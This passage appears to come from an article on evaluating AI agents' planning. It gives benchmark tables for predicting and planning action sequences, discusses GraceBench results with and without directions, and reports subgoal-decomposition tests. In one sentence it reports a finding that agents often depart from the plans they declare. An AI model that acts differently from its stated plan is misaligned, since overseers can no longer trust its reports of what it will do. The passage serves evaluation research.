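| Model | Predict | Plan | Plan, solutions of 10 actions or fewer | Plan, solutions over 30 actions |
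|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98.0% | 74.9% | 88.2% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 77.2% | 99.7% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 70.9% | 98.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 31.6% | 61.4% | 6.1% |

The Predict test resembles a test with a supplied plan, since the model only has to follow the given actions correctly. The strongest models remained fairly accurate on long sequences but often failed to write long plans themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 still predicted the result correctly 77% of the time with 26 or more actions. But Predict and the planning test use different maps, so dividing one score by the other would repeat the mistake of the simple formula.

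Removing directions may have had so little effect on GraceBench because its tasks require too little planning to expose weaknesses in agents' planning. Its verified routes average seven steps, and the results by length suggest that strong models rarely fail to plan that few actions in the grid world. Phone apps also show most of the available options on the screen.

In a third test, the model must break a mission into subgoals. Malek and colleagues run the model's list as written, then run it again with a program that can fill in missing subgoals. The models' success rates were between 36% and 72% without the program and between 76% and 89% with it. The models usually understood the mission but left out necessary steps, such as opening a door. On missions needing ten or more subgoals, no model wrote a list that worked without the program.

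This approach distinguishes misunderstanding the goal from leaving out steps, which the gap between levels can't do. But the setting is artificial because the model must write the whole plan before acting. A low score partly reflects that restriction and the solver's conventions, such as including an instruction to drop an object after picking it up.

### What level gaps can diagnose

Level gaps are still useful for deciding how to write instructions. They measure how a particular text affects an agent's success in a working environment, without requiring a reference plan or a judge of plans. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 10-point loss recurs in repeated runs, its users should consider supplying directions, whatever the reason for the loss.

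Finding the reason for a gap between levels takes more evidence. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with directions and 40% with the goal alone, and repeated runs confirm the gap. Researchers can ask it to write a plan before each goal-only run. If the plans for the failed runs are wrong, and correcting them closes most of the gap, planning is a likely cause. If the plans were right, the directions may have helped by showing where the controls are. Researchers also need to check the agent's actions, because Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they declare.

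A gap of zero should be interpreted as carefully as a large one, because an agent can succeed equally often at both levels and still behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on GraceBench with and without directions, but the model strayed more often without them.
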